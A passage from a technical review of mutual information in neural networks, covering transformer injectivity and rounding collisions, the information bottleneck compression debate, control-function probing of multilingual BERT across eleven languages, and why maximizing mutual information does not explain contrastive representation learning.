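Probing experiments often combine several vectors into one. Pimentel and colleagues, for instance, averaged the vectors of the pieces into which BERT splits a word. Averaging is not injective, since 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2. Averages of context-dependent vectors are unlikely to coincide exactly, but a theorem about the last token's state does not prove that they never do.

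Some architectures also fall outside the theorem. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and this abrupt choice is not real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that one can also create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

### Rounding and representational collapse

On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same state. A state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so if each number takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts much longer prompts.

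Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will type, so they count for little in mutual information, which weights each input by its probability. A collision can remove information only about the inputs that share a state. With 16 part-of-speech tags, the loss is at most 4 bits for each of those inputs, so if one input in a million shared its state with another, the average loss would be at most 0.000004 bits. The collision tests compare sampled prompts only with one another, so they do not measure the proportion of inputs that share a state, but they suggest that it is small for ordinary text.

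Some prompts that people might type produce nearly identical final states. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token one more time. They proved that the final states of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, if the model's information about position fades with distance, and called this representational collapse.

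Attention can lose information because it takes weighted averages, which are then rounded. With equal weights, the average of one 0 and 49 ones is 0.98, and with 50 ones it is about 0.9804. An observer with exact numbers could work out the length of the sequence from either average. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only multiples of 1/256 in this range. It rounds both averages to 251/256, so no later layer can recover the difference.

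Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, the differences between states were already close to the limit of the machine's precision for strings of about 50 ones. The states stayed apart in longer strings when the digits varied, and a comma after every third digit kept them well separated. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and at around 300 digits it started answering "one". In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to partly counter this mixing of information between tokens by having many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, which slows the mixing between the others.

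All of this is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that the distance between two states is above zero in exact arithmetic but sets no minimum. Barbero and colleagues show that the distance can become arbitrarily small. Ordinary text and code contain few pairs of long prompts that differ by one repeated digit, so the collision tests were unlikely to include the difficult cases. Exact collisions do occur in transformers that have neither a causal mask nor positional information. Their states depend only on the proportions of the tokens, so "10" and "1100" are indistinguishable whatever the weights.

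Experiments with quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, got different results because they rounded different things. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, which can still compute its states at higher precision. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves and, in one version of Llama-3.1-8B, found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, most of them in the deeper layers.

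He also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. If the rounding step is δ, each of the d numbers in a state moves by at most δ/2, so the state as a whole moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two states that start a distance m apart therefore stay distinct as long as

δ < m/√d

For ordinary prompts, m is fairly large and 8 bits were enough, but for two long strings of 1s whose lengths differ by one, m may be so small that even 16 bits are too few.

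Rounding can also move states without merging them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. For the same prompt, the states in the two formats were 0.002 apart at the first layer and 0.93 apart at the last. As a rough comparison, the closest two prompts in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.620 apart. A computer that repeats a calculation with the same settings makes the same rounding errors, so the prompts remain distinguishable. But someone who recomputes a state in another format to match it against a stored one could pick the wrong prompt.

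### The dispute over compression

An earlier debate about mutual information concerned the same point. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked each layer's mutual information with the label and with the input during training. They reported that layers first gain information about the label and then, over a much longer period, lose information about the input. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

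Their network had 12 binary inputs, which make 4,096 equally likely patterns, so H(X) is 12 bits. Its layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used the tanh activation function, which maps different numbers to different values between −1 and 1. With randomly initialized weights, such a network almost surely gives each of the 4,096 patterns a different representation, even in a layer of two neurons. I(X;R) should then be 12 bits at every layer throughout training, with no compression to observe.

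The measured values fell because of how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated them. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin an output fell into. Suppose a neuron responds to four equally likely inputs with 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These values fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. Later in training, the weights have grown and the outputs are 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. All four now fall into the top bin, so the estimate is zero, although the true mutual information is still 2 bits.

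Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that for deterministic functions, mutual information is insensitive to complexity, and that even shuffling the input patterns at random leaves it unchanged. To address this, they add a little noise, which has much the same effect as bins because it makes nearby states hard to tell apart. The mutual information then depends on the distances between states, but also on the amount of noise, which the researcher chooses.

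*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) summarizes two replies to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who thought that random fluctuations in training drove compression. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that compression depends strongly on the activation function and the estimator, and that some networks generalize without showing the same pattern. They also found something like compression when training used all the data at every step, which removes those fluctuations. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then showed that in deterministic networks, binned estimates can track how tightly the states cluster rather than how much information they lose.

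According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), Saxe and colleagues attributed the compression pattern to tanh, whose outputs crowd together near −1 and 1, and did not find it with ReLU. If information were really lost, we would expect the opposite, since ReLU can map different inputs to the same output and tanh cannot. The 2022 paper's own estimates, for a network that classifies handwritten digits, do show both phases, fitting and then compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used another estimator on the same kind of task and found no clear large-scale compression after the initial fitting. Clustering may well matter for how networks generalize, but it depends on distances between states, which mutual information ignores.

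### Does layer 8 know more than layer 2?

The statement "layer 8 has more information about syntax than layer 2" cannot be true if "information" means mutual information. The network computes layer 8 from layer 2, so the data-processing inequality rules it out for whole layers, with or without injectivity. This also holds after rounding, because a rounded layer 8 is still a function of a rounded layer 2. If the layers are injective, they have exactly the same amount of information. For a single word's vector, the inequality alone does not rule out an increase, but injectivity again implies that the amount is the same at every layer after the embeddings.

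The theorem covers a transformer's random initial weights as well as its trained ones, so in exact arithmetic the last token's state has the same mutual information with any property of the prompt before and after training. A trained model may still be far more useful to a probe. When a linear classifier predicts syntax better from layer 8 than from layer 2, or from a trained network than from an untrained one, there is a real difference in what that classifier can extract from the vectors with the data it has.

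## Control functions: how much context adds to the word alone

A probe on BERT's vectors can get most parts of speech right just by recognizing the word, since "cheese", for example, is a noun in nearly every sentence. To find out what the context adds, a researcher has to subtract what the word alone reveals. Pimentel and colleagues used a control function, which removes the context from the representation, instead of randomizing the labels as Hewitt and Liang did.

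### From a vector back to a word

The control function c combines two simpler functions. One, called id, maps BERT's vector for a word in a sentence back to the word itself, which is the baseline B. The other, called e, looks that word up in a list and returns a vector that does not depend on the sentence:

c(R) = e(id(R)) = e(B)

BERT's two vectors for "love" in "love is blind" and "we love cheese" both become the same vector.

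The function id exists as long as BERT never gives two different words the same vector. This is a weaker assumption than requiring every vector to identify its whole sentence. For GPT-style models, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies the weaker assumption. In practice, researchers don't need to compute id because they have the text and can read the word from it.

Pimentel and colleagues used two main versions of e. The first returns fastText embeddings, which are trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and build each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. The second is a one-hot control, which gives each word its own arbitrary code, and the probe learns a vector for that word from the labelled data.

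By the data-processing inequality, neither id nor e can add information:

I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;B) ≥ I(Y;c(R))

If e gives different words different vectors, it loses nothing, and the last two quantities are equal.

### The gain as conditional mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues define the gain as the difference between the two ends of that line:

G = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

The label entropy H(Y) cancels.

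The gain equals I(Y;R|c(R)), the information that R provides about Y for someone who already knows c(R). By definition,

I(Y;R|c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R,c(R))

R determines c(R), so conditioning on c(R) as well as R changes nothing, and H(Y|R,c(R)) = H(Y|R). Substituting this gives the gain. The proof requires the baseline to be a function of R. If the baseline contained information that R lacked, the difference between the two mutual informations would no longer be a conditional mutual information and could be negative.

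Suppose a corpus contains only the words "love" and "cheese", equally often. "Cheese" is always a noun. "Love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and the context always determines which. A quarter of the labels are verbs, so the label entropy H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Knowing the word leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for "love" and none for "cheese", or 0.5 bits on average, so the word supplies 0.311 bits. The contextual vector supplies all 0.811 bits, so the gain from context is 0.5 bits.

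### Bounds on the gain

With real data, a researcher trains one probe, q₁, on R and another, q₂, on c(R), and subtracts their cross-entropies:

Ĝ = H_q₂(Y|c(R)) − H_q₁(Y|R)

Each cross-entropy is too high by the KL divergence of its own probe. Writing KL₁ and KL₂ for the two averages gives

G = Ĝ + KL₁ − KL₂

Neither divergence can be negative, so leaving out one or the other gives a bound on each side:

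Ĝ − KL₂ ≤ G ≤ Ĝ + KL₁

The upper bound involves the error of the probe on BERT, and the lower bound involves the error of the probe on the control. Nobody knows either error, but substituting the definition of Ĝ shows what each bound depends on:

Ĝ + KL₁ = H_q₂(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

Ĝ − KL₂ = H(Y|c(R)) − H_q₁(Y|R)

A better control probe therefore lowers the upper bound, and a better probe on BERT raises the lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues pair the control probe with the lower bound and the BERT probe with the upper bound, but this does not affect their procedure, because they train both probes as well as possible.

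Since H(Y|R) is never negative, the first of these equations also implies that the true gain cannot exceed the control probe's cross-entropy, which a researcher can calculate.

### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020 on multilingual BERT, a model trained on text in many languages. They used annotated sentences in eleven languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of corpora that share one scheme of grammatical labels.

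Besides parts of speech, they probed for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". For this task, the probe received the vectors of the word and its head side by side, and the control replaced both with context-free vectors.

For each estimate, the probe was again the best of 50 randomly configured multilayer perceptrons, with each hidden layer half as wide as the one before. The table shows the estimated gains in bits, with percentages of H(Y) in brackets.

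| Language | Training words (parts of speech) | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText | Dependency label, over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.44 (14.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) | 0.77 (19.0%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.25 (7.6%) | 0.17 (4.1%) | 0.55 (13.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) | 0.89 (19.9%) |
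| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.54 (17.1%) | 0.10 (2.2%) | 1.15 (26.0%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.26 (8.0%) | 0.36 (8.6%) | 0.75 (18.0%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) | 0.36 (8.7%) | 1.10 (26.4%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.74 (23.2%) | 0.26 (6.5%) | 0.87 (21.6%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.99 (31.4%) | 0.06 (1.6%) | 1.27 (33.7%) |
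| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.51 (18.6%) | 0.23 (6.2%) | 0.76 (20.9%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) | 0.05 (1.2%) | 0.89 (22.4%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.22 (6.9%) | 0.30 (8.0%) | 0.46 (11.9%) |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, though the gain was below 5% in five of them. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

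That figure makes the difference look smaller than it is, because it is a share of the total label entropy, and the word and its head already remove most of that entropy. For English dependency labels, the fastText probe leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText. Accuracy rises from 78% with fastText to 91% with BERT.

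Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, since the Marathi and Telugu test sets have only a few hundred words each and the published results don't include margins of error.

### Why an estimated gain can be negative

BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about part of speech than the words they came from. Yet in Turkish the BERT probe had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits and the fastText probe 0.23 bits, so the estimated gain from context was −0.13 bits.

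The equation G = Ĝ + KL₁ − KL₂ explains how this happens. The true gain is at least zero, so KL₁ must be at least 0.13 bits larger than KL₂. The probe on BERT was further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText, and the difference was larger than any advantage BERT's vectors had. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the small training set. To match the fastText probe, a probe on BERT would have to learn to recognize each Turkish word from its many contextual vectors, and then learn the information about the word's behavior that fastText embeddings already reflect, all from about 38,000 tagged words.

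For Turkish, the fastText probe also gives a tighter lower bound for BERT than the probe trained on BERT itself. It shows that the word alone carries at least 3.03 − 0.23 = 2.80 bits about the tag, and BERT's vectors must carry at least as much. The probe trained on BERT gives a lower bound of only 2.67 bits. Under the principle that the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, the bound for BERT should therefore come from fastText and not from BERT's vectors, which is a strange way to study BERT. Hewitt and colleagues later dealt with the problem by giving the probe the baseline and the representation together.

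Positive estimates can be just as wrong. FastText and one-hot codes both identify the word, so the true gain over each is the same. In Tamil, however, BERT's estimated gain is −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over the one-hot control, and the whole difference of 1.10 bits is error in the control probes. A one-hot probe learns nothing about words missing from its training data, so it can only guess their tags, for example by choosing the most common one, whereas fastText gives an unfamiliar word a vector similar to those of related words. The one-hot probe tagged 64% of Tamil words correctly, and the fastText probe tagged 89%.

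Pimentel and Cotterell confirmed the point the next year by training probes on increasing amounts of data. With little data, random word embeddings gave much less usable information than fastText, but in English the gap slowly narrowed as the training data grew.

The published numbers for English parts of speech put rough limits on the true gain. It cannot exceed 0.39 bits, the cross-entropy of the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(Y|B) at 0.26 bits by counting how often each word occurs with each tag. This estimate tends to be too low, because a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous. Subtracting the BERT probe's cross-entropy of 0.23 bits therefore gives a lower limit of about 0.03 bits. The figures of 0.16 over fastText and 0.41 over one-hot codes are both estimates of this same gain, so the second is too high. In the other ten languages, the same calculation gives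 a lower limit below zero, which doesn't narrow the range.

### Do perfect probes describe only language?

Suppose both probes were perfect, so that KL₁ and KL₂ were zero. If every vector also identifies its sentence and the word's position in it, then R carries the same information about Y as X does, and the gain becomes

G = I(Y;X) − I(Y;B) = I(Y;X|B)

This is how much a sentence reveals about a word's label beyond what the word alone reveals. It does not depend on BERT, so Pimentel and colleagues say that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

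The conclusion follows from the two assumptions. With a perfect probe, the gain would be the same for every model whose vectors identify the sentence, including one with random weights, so comparing gains could not show that one of these models represents grammar better than another.

However, the assumption about the vectors matters as much as the one about the probes. As Hewitt and colleagues note, a representation that is not injective may lose information, and a perfect probe would detect the loss. If the representation were fastText, the gain would be zero. For a GPT-style model, whose vectors cannot reflect later words, the gain would include only what the preceding text adds. We can therefore use perfect probes to learn whether a representation has lost information about Y, but not how it arranges the information it keeps.

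"Language" is also a little too broad, because I(Y;X|B) depends on which sentences are in the corpus and on the conventions the annotators followed. Finer tags that depended more on context could have made the gain larger with the same sentences and the same BERT.

Leaving aside sampling error, no representation of a sentence can add more information to the word alone than the fastText probe's cross-entropy. For Czech parts of speech, this limit is 0.11 bits, or about 3% of the label entropy. For Turkish, it is 0.23 bits, or about 8%. Pimentel and colleagues were right to conclude that part-of-speech tagging leaves little room for a contextual model to show an advantage, at least where there is enough data. In Marathi, the limit is 0.90 bits, or 28%, which is too loose to support the same conclusion.

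Later that year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed in *Pareto Probing* that choosing probes purely for accuracy reveals something only about the sentence. They called part-of-speech and dependency labelling "toyish" tasks and proposed full dependency parsing, in which the probe must also identify which words depend on which. On that task, they found a wide gap between contextual and context-free representations.

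### What is left for probing

One option is to accept the argument and use language models to measure language. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, which studied prosody, the melody, loudness and timing of speech. Using English audiobooks, they predicted how each word sounded, first from its fastText embedding and then from language models that also saw the surrounding words. The word alone supplied about 0.84 of the 1.01 bits that the text provided about a word's prominence, but only 0.09 of the 0.43 bits about its loudness. Wolf and colleagues retrained the language models for each task. In an ordinary probing study, this would change what is being studied, but here the models were only used to measure English.

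Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology*, extended the method to pitch in ten languages. With fastText, words gave an average of about 1.3 bits of information about pitch in four tonal languages, such as Cantonese, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, and about 0.3 bits in four languages, such as English, where it does not. With multilingual BERT and the whole sentence, this difference almost disappeared, perhaps because context reveals other things that affect pitch, such as whether the sentence is a question.

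Unequal errors affect these studies too. Wilcox and colleagues point out that the 2023 method could produce negative values, because it used a more flexible model for pitch on its own than for pitch given the text. Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025) found in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* that five to eight preceding words and about one following word predicted prosody better than longer stretches did. They call this "theoretically impossible", since extra context cannot reduce mutual information, and suspect that their models had not learned to ignore unhelpful words.

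The difficulty of extracting information, which a perfect probe would eliminate, is what interests anyone studying BERT rather than Turkish or English. The negative gain in Turkish is a poor estimate of mutual information, but it is good evidence that, with 38,000 tagged words, these probes learned part of speech more easily from fastText than from multilingual BERT. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They knew of no attempt to do so, though a footnote mentions one possible exception, the theory of V-information that Yilun Xu and colleagues had published the same year.

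## Why maximizing mutual information does not explain good representations

Researchers have used mutual information to train networks as well as to describe them. If a good representation contains a lot of information about the input, then training an encoder, the network that computes the representation, to increase that information should improve the representation. Several methods based on this idea produced excellent image representations in 2018 and 2019. Why they worked is not obvious, because an injective encoder preserves all the information in its input even before training.

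### Two views of one input

In 1988, Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle, which is to choose the encoder g that maximizes I(X;g(X)), possibly under constraints. Without constraints, the principle is of little use because an encoder that copies its input is already optimal. Later methods use two views of each input, X′ and X″, such as the top and bottom halves of an image or two random crops of it. Two encoders, which may be the same network, turn these views into representations R′ and R″ and are trained to maximize I(R′;R″).

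Two crops of a photograph of a dog both show the dog, but their pixel noise differs. An encoder can drop information that the two views don't share without reducing I(R′;R″), and it can learn what to drop without labels. Most of this literature calls a representation good if a linear probe does well on it.

### The InfoNCE estimate

Nobody can compute I(R′;R″) exactly for real images, so these methods maximize an estimate of it. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced the most popular one, InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It starts with a batch of K pairs of representations. For each r′ᵢ, one of the K candidates r″₁, …, r″_K is its true partner and the others come from other inputs. A function f, the critic, scores how well r′ᵢ goes with each candidate. The estimate is

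I_NCE = E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log₂ ( exp f(r′ᵢ, r″ᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(r′ᵢ, r″ⱼ) ) ) ]

and the encoders and the critic train together to make it as large as possible. Apart from the factor 1/K in the denominator, the fraction is a softmax, the probability that the critic gives to the true partner. Taking that factor out gives

I_NCE = log₂ K − cross-entropy of picking the true partner

This has the same form as the bound for a probe, H(Y) − H_q(Y|R). The label is the position of the true partner among K candidates, which has an entropy of log₂ K bits, and the critic takes the place of the probe. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K. With a batch of 128 pairs, it is at most 7 bits. If the two views share 20 bits, the estimate will be at least 13 bits too low, and reaching 20 would require a batch of more than a million pairs.

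Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, since the original derivation relied on an approximation. The bound is also loose below its ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that if the true value is I bits, even a perfect critic gives at most

I − log₂( 1 + (2^I − 1)/K )

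When the true mutual information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. With 128 candidates the ceiling is 7 bits, but when the true value is also 7 bits, the estimate can reach only 6.01 bits.

The best critic scores a pair of representations by the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It may also add any term that depends on only one of the two. In practice, researchers choose the critic from a restricted class. A bilinear critic computes r′ᵀWr″ with a learned matrix W. A separable critic passes each vector through its own small network and takes the inner product of the outputs. An MLP critic feeds both vectors into one network, so it can learn more complicated relations between them.

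### Experiments with halved digits

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether mutual information explains the success of these methods. They cut images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in half, and used the top half as X′ and the bottom half as X″. After training the encoders, they fitted a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85% of the time, and neural networks trained with labels reached about 94%. Most of the experiments used a bilinear critic and batches of 128, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

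Besides InfoNCE, they used a bound named NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

I_NWJ = E_matched[f] − (1/e) E_mismatched[exp f]

The bound is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The batch size does not limit how large it can be.

The first experiment used encoders that cannot lose information. Each encoder had 30 RealNVP layers. Each layer shifts some of its numbers by an amount that it computes from the others, so subtracting the same amount undoes the shift. The mutual information between the representations, I(R′;R″), therefore equals that between the inputs, I(X′;X″), whatever the weights, and training on the true mutual information would leave the weights unchanged. Yet both estimates of it rose during training, and the accuracy of the linear classifier rose with them, exceeding its accuracy on raw pixels. The rise in the estimates must have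 come from something other than the amount of information.

The same architecture can also produce bad representations. Tschannen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize digits from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to make that classifier's predictions uniform over the ten digits. At first the encoder nearly copied its input, so a separate linear classifier, used only for evaluation, did as well on the encoder's output as on pixels. As training went on, the evaluation classifier did significantly worse, although the encoder remained invertible and its mutual information stayed at the maximum. They also imagine using a lossless compression program such as PNG as the encoder. A linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels.

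Tschannen and colleagues also tested encoders that could discard information but started close to the identity. They added the same random noise to both halves of each image, so an encoder that maximized mutual information would have to preserve the noise. During training, classification improved but the encoders became harder to invert, which suggests that they were suppressing part of the noise. This result is less conclusive than the one with encoders that are invertible by design, because a function that is hard to invert numerically may still lose no information.

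With the NWJ bound, the bilinear critic led to the best representations even though it gave the lowest estimate of mutual information. The MLP critic gave the highest estimate, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. If InfoMax were right, a more flexible critic should help, because it can only tighten the best achievable bound. Accuracy followed much the same pattern with InfoNCE, but the estimates there hardly distinguish the three critics because all of them came close to the 7-bit ceiling.

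Finally, Tschannen and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder to reach the same estimate of mutual information, either 2.9 or 5.8 bits. One was an MLP with 238,000 weights, and the other was a convolutional network with 220,000. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. The convolutional encoders gave clearly better representations with both estimators. When trained with labels, both architectures reached about 94% accuracy, so the convolutional network was not simply better at recognizing half-digits. The true mutual information may have differed, since only the lower bounds were equal.

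### The argument from invariance

Suppose a representation consists of two independent random bits, (a, b), and the label is a. A linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the first bit. Now replace the representation with (c, b), where c is 1 if a and b differ and 0 otherwise. The change is injective, because c and b together determine a, so the representation still has 1 bit of information about the label. But the label is now 1 exactly when c and b differ, so no linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right.

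Tschannen and colleagues make an argument of the same form. An invertible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged but can make a representation much more or less useful, so the amount of information cannot account for the difference in usefulness. One pair of encoders with equal information and unequal usefulness is enough to show this, so it matters little that the experiments were small. The amount of information also cannot explain why a linear probe scores differently on two injective layers.

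Information still matters. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has no mutual information with anything, and no probe can use its output. Tschannen and colleagues ask whether maximizing mutual information is a good objective and answer, "Possibly, but it is clearly not sufficient." Linsker's original proposal also allowed for constraints, and one can still defend InfoMax by saying that successful methods maximize information under the right ones. But then the explanation for why some encoders with maximal information are better than others has to come from the constraints.

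### The choice of views

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) propose that the quality of the representation depends largely on the choice of views. According to their InfoMin principle, the best views share all the information that matters for the task and nothing else. Among views that each keep all the input's information about the label Y, the best are therefore those with the smallest I(X′;X″). The encoder loses information about Y when the views share too little and keeps irrelevant detail when they share too much.

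To test this, Tian and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of 64 × 64 patches from the same photograph, with the second patch shifted by d pixels both horizontally and vertically. As they increased d from 64 to 384, the InfoNCE estimate fell, but a linear classifier's accuracy rose to a peak at d = 128 and then fell on both test datasets. They then used stronger random distortions to reduce what the views share. A linear classifier on the resulting representation reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, an earlier contrastive method that used the same type of network.

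This is good evidence that more shared information is not always better. It also helps explain which information an encoder keeps. The best views depend on the task. For example, views that differ in brightness train an encoder to ignore brightness, which is unhelpful for telling the time of day. But the InfoMin theorem does not explain how an encoder arranges the information. Under the theorem, an encoder is optimal if it keeps everything one view reveals about the other and as little else as possible. Both conditions are about mutual information, so a scrambled version of an optimal encoder is also optimal.

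### The critic and the geometry

The form of the critic is one possible explanation for how the information is arranged. For any fixed r″, a bilinear score r′ᵀWr″ is linear in r′, so an encoder trained with this critic has to make the shared information linearly accessible, which is also what a linear probe measures. An MLP critic can use information that is less linearly accessible, so the encoder doesn't have to untangle it as much. This is consistent with the finding that the weaker critic produced better representations. V-information includes this kind of restriction in its definition by counting only the information a limited predictor can use.

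Tschannen and colleagues similarly connect InfoNCE to metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together. With one shared encoder and a symmetric inner-product critic, InfoNCE is the same as an existing metric-learning loss, apart from constants and a change of sign. InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information only if the pairs in a batch are independent, but van den Oord and colleagues got better speech representations when the wrong candidates came from the same speaker, which makes the pairs dependent. With dependent pairs, the estimate can exceed the true mutual information, as Tschannen and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data. The metric-learning view makes sense of the speech result, because using difficult wrong candidates is a common way to improve training in metric learning.

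Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the contrastive loss does to the vectors themselves. Many methods scale every representation to length 1, so that it lies on a sphere, and use its inner product with another, divided by a constant τ, as the score. As the number M of wrong candidates grows, the loss minus log M approaches

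−(1/τ) E[r′·r″] + E[ log E[ exp(r·r⁻/τ) ] ]

where r⁻ is the representation of an unrelated input. The term with r′·r″ is lowest when matching views have identical vectors, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The other term is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity.

Maximizing mutual information is a weaker requirement than alignment and uniformity. Mutual information equals H(R′) − H(R′|R″), and uniformity does favour a large H(R′). But alignment requires the two vectors to be close, while H(R′|R″) is low whenever R″ determines R′, even if they are far apart.

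Wang and Isola also trained encoders on alignment and uniformity directly, without the contrastive loss. The table gives the accuracy of the best encoder of each kind. For ImageNet, the contrastive figure is an average of five runs.

| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 images | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 67.69% |
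| Movie reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Customer reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The gains on images are small, and the results on text are worse. Stronger evidence comes from further training of a poorly trained STL-10 encoder. Its accuracy fell when only alignment or only uniformity improved, and rose when both improved.

Alignment and uniformity do not fully determine which different images are represented near each other. Suppose an encoder achieves both perfectly, and someone then shuffles the points of the sphere in a way that keeps them evenly spread. Matching views still coincide, but the dogs may now be scattered among the cars. In practice the loss does discourage such a shuffle, because real encoders bring matching views close together without making them identical, and the shuffle would separate many of these pairs. But whether two different dogs end up near each other must also depend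 on the encoder's architecture and on how similar the views of the two dogs are. The difference between convolutional and MLP encoders also suggests that architecture matters.

### Recent information-based accounts

If InfoNCE worked because it measures mutual information, a more accurate estimator should produce better representations. Ryu and colleagues added an option to the critic's task, that none of the candidates is the true partner, which removes the arbitrary term from the best critic's score. This made the estimates of mutual information much more accurate, but the representations did no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning succeeds by learning structured density ratios, in which one vector for each view is enough to compute how strongly the two views are related.

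Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, keep mutual information but measure how much of it the encoder loses:

loss = I(X′;X″) − I(R′;X″)

They prove that the error on a later task is at most a constant times (√loss + ε), where ε is the error from distorting the inputs to make the views. This is an advance because it turns the information account into a guarantee. However, the information loss is zero for every invertible encoder, including PNG. The guarantee can hold for such encoders only if the predictor for the later task is flexible enough to undo the encoding, so we cannot tell from information loss alone how well a linear probe will do.

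*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (Sabby, Sui and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to revive the mutual information explanation. It starts from a lower bound on mutual information with two terms: one pulls matching views together, and the other pushes unrelated inputs apart. Some successful methods, such as SimSiam, have no explicit term that pushes inputs apart. Instead, they add a small network called a predictor to one of their two branches. The predictor had seemed to be a practical trick, but Sabby and colleagues argue that it does the job of the missing term. When they removed it from SimSiam, the representations collapsed. When they removed it but added the missing term explicitly, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, recovered to 88.4%, close to the original 89.7%.

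This explains why training needs something to prevent collapse, but not which method works best. Among the methods that update the two branches in turn, Sabby and colleagues' prototype had the highest estimated mutual information, yet it scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10 while BYOL scored 91.3%. Sabby and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the invariance of mutual information, and call mutual information a foundation of this kind of learning rather than its ultimate objective. The estimates are also unreliable measures of the true mutual information. The critic was cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the main bound could not have exceeded 2.9 bits however much information the views shared.

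### How much information a sample can certify

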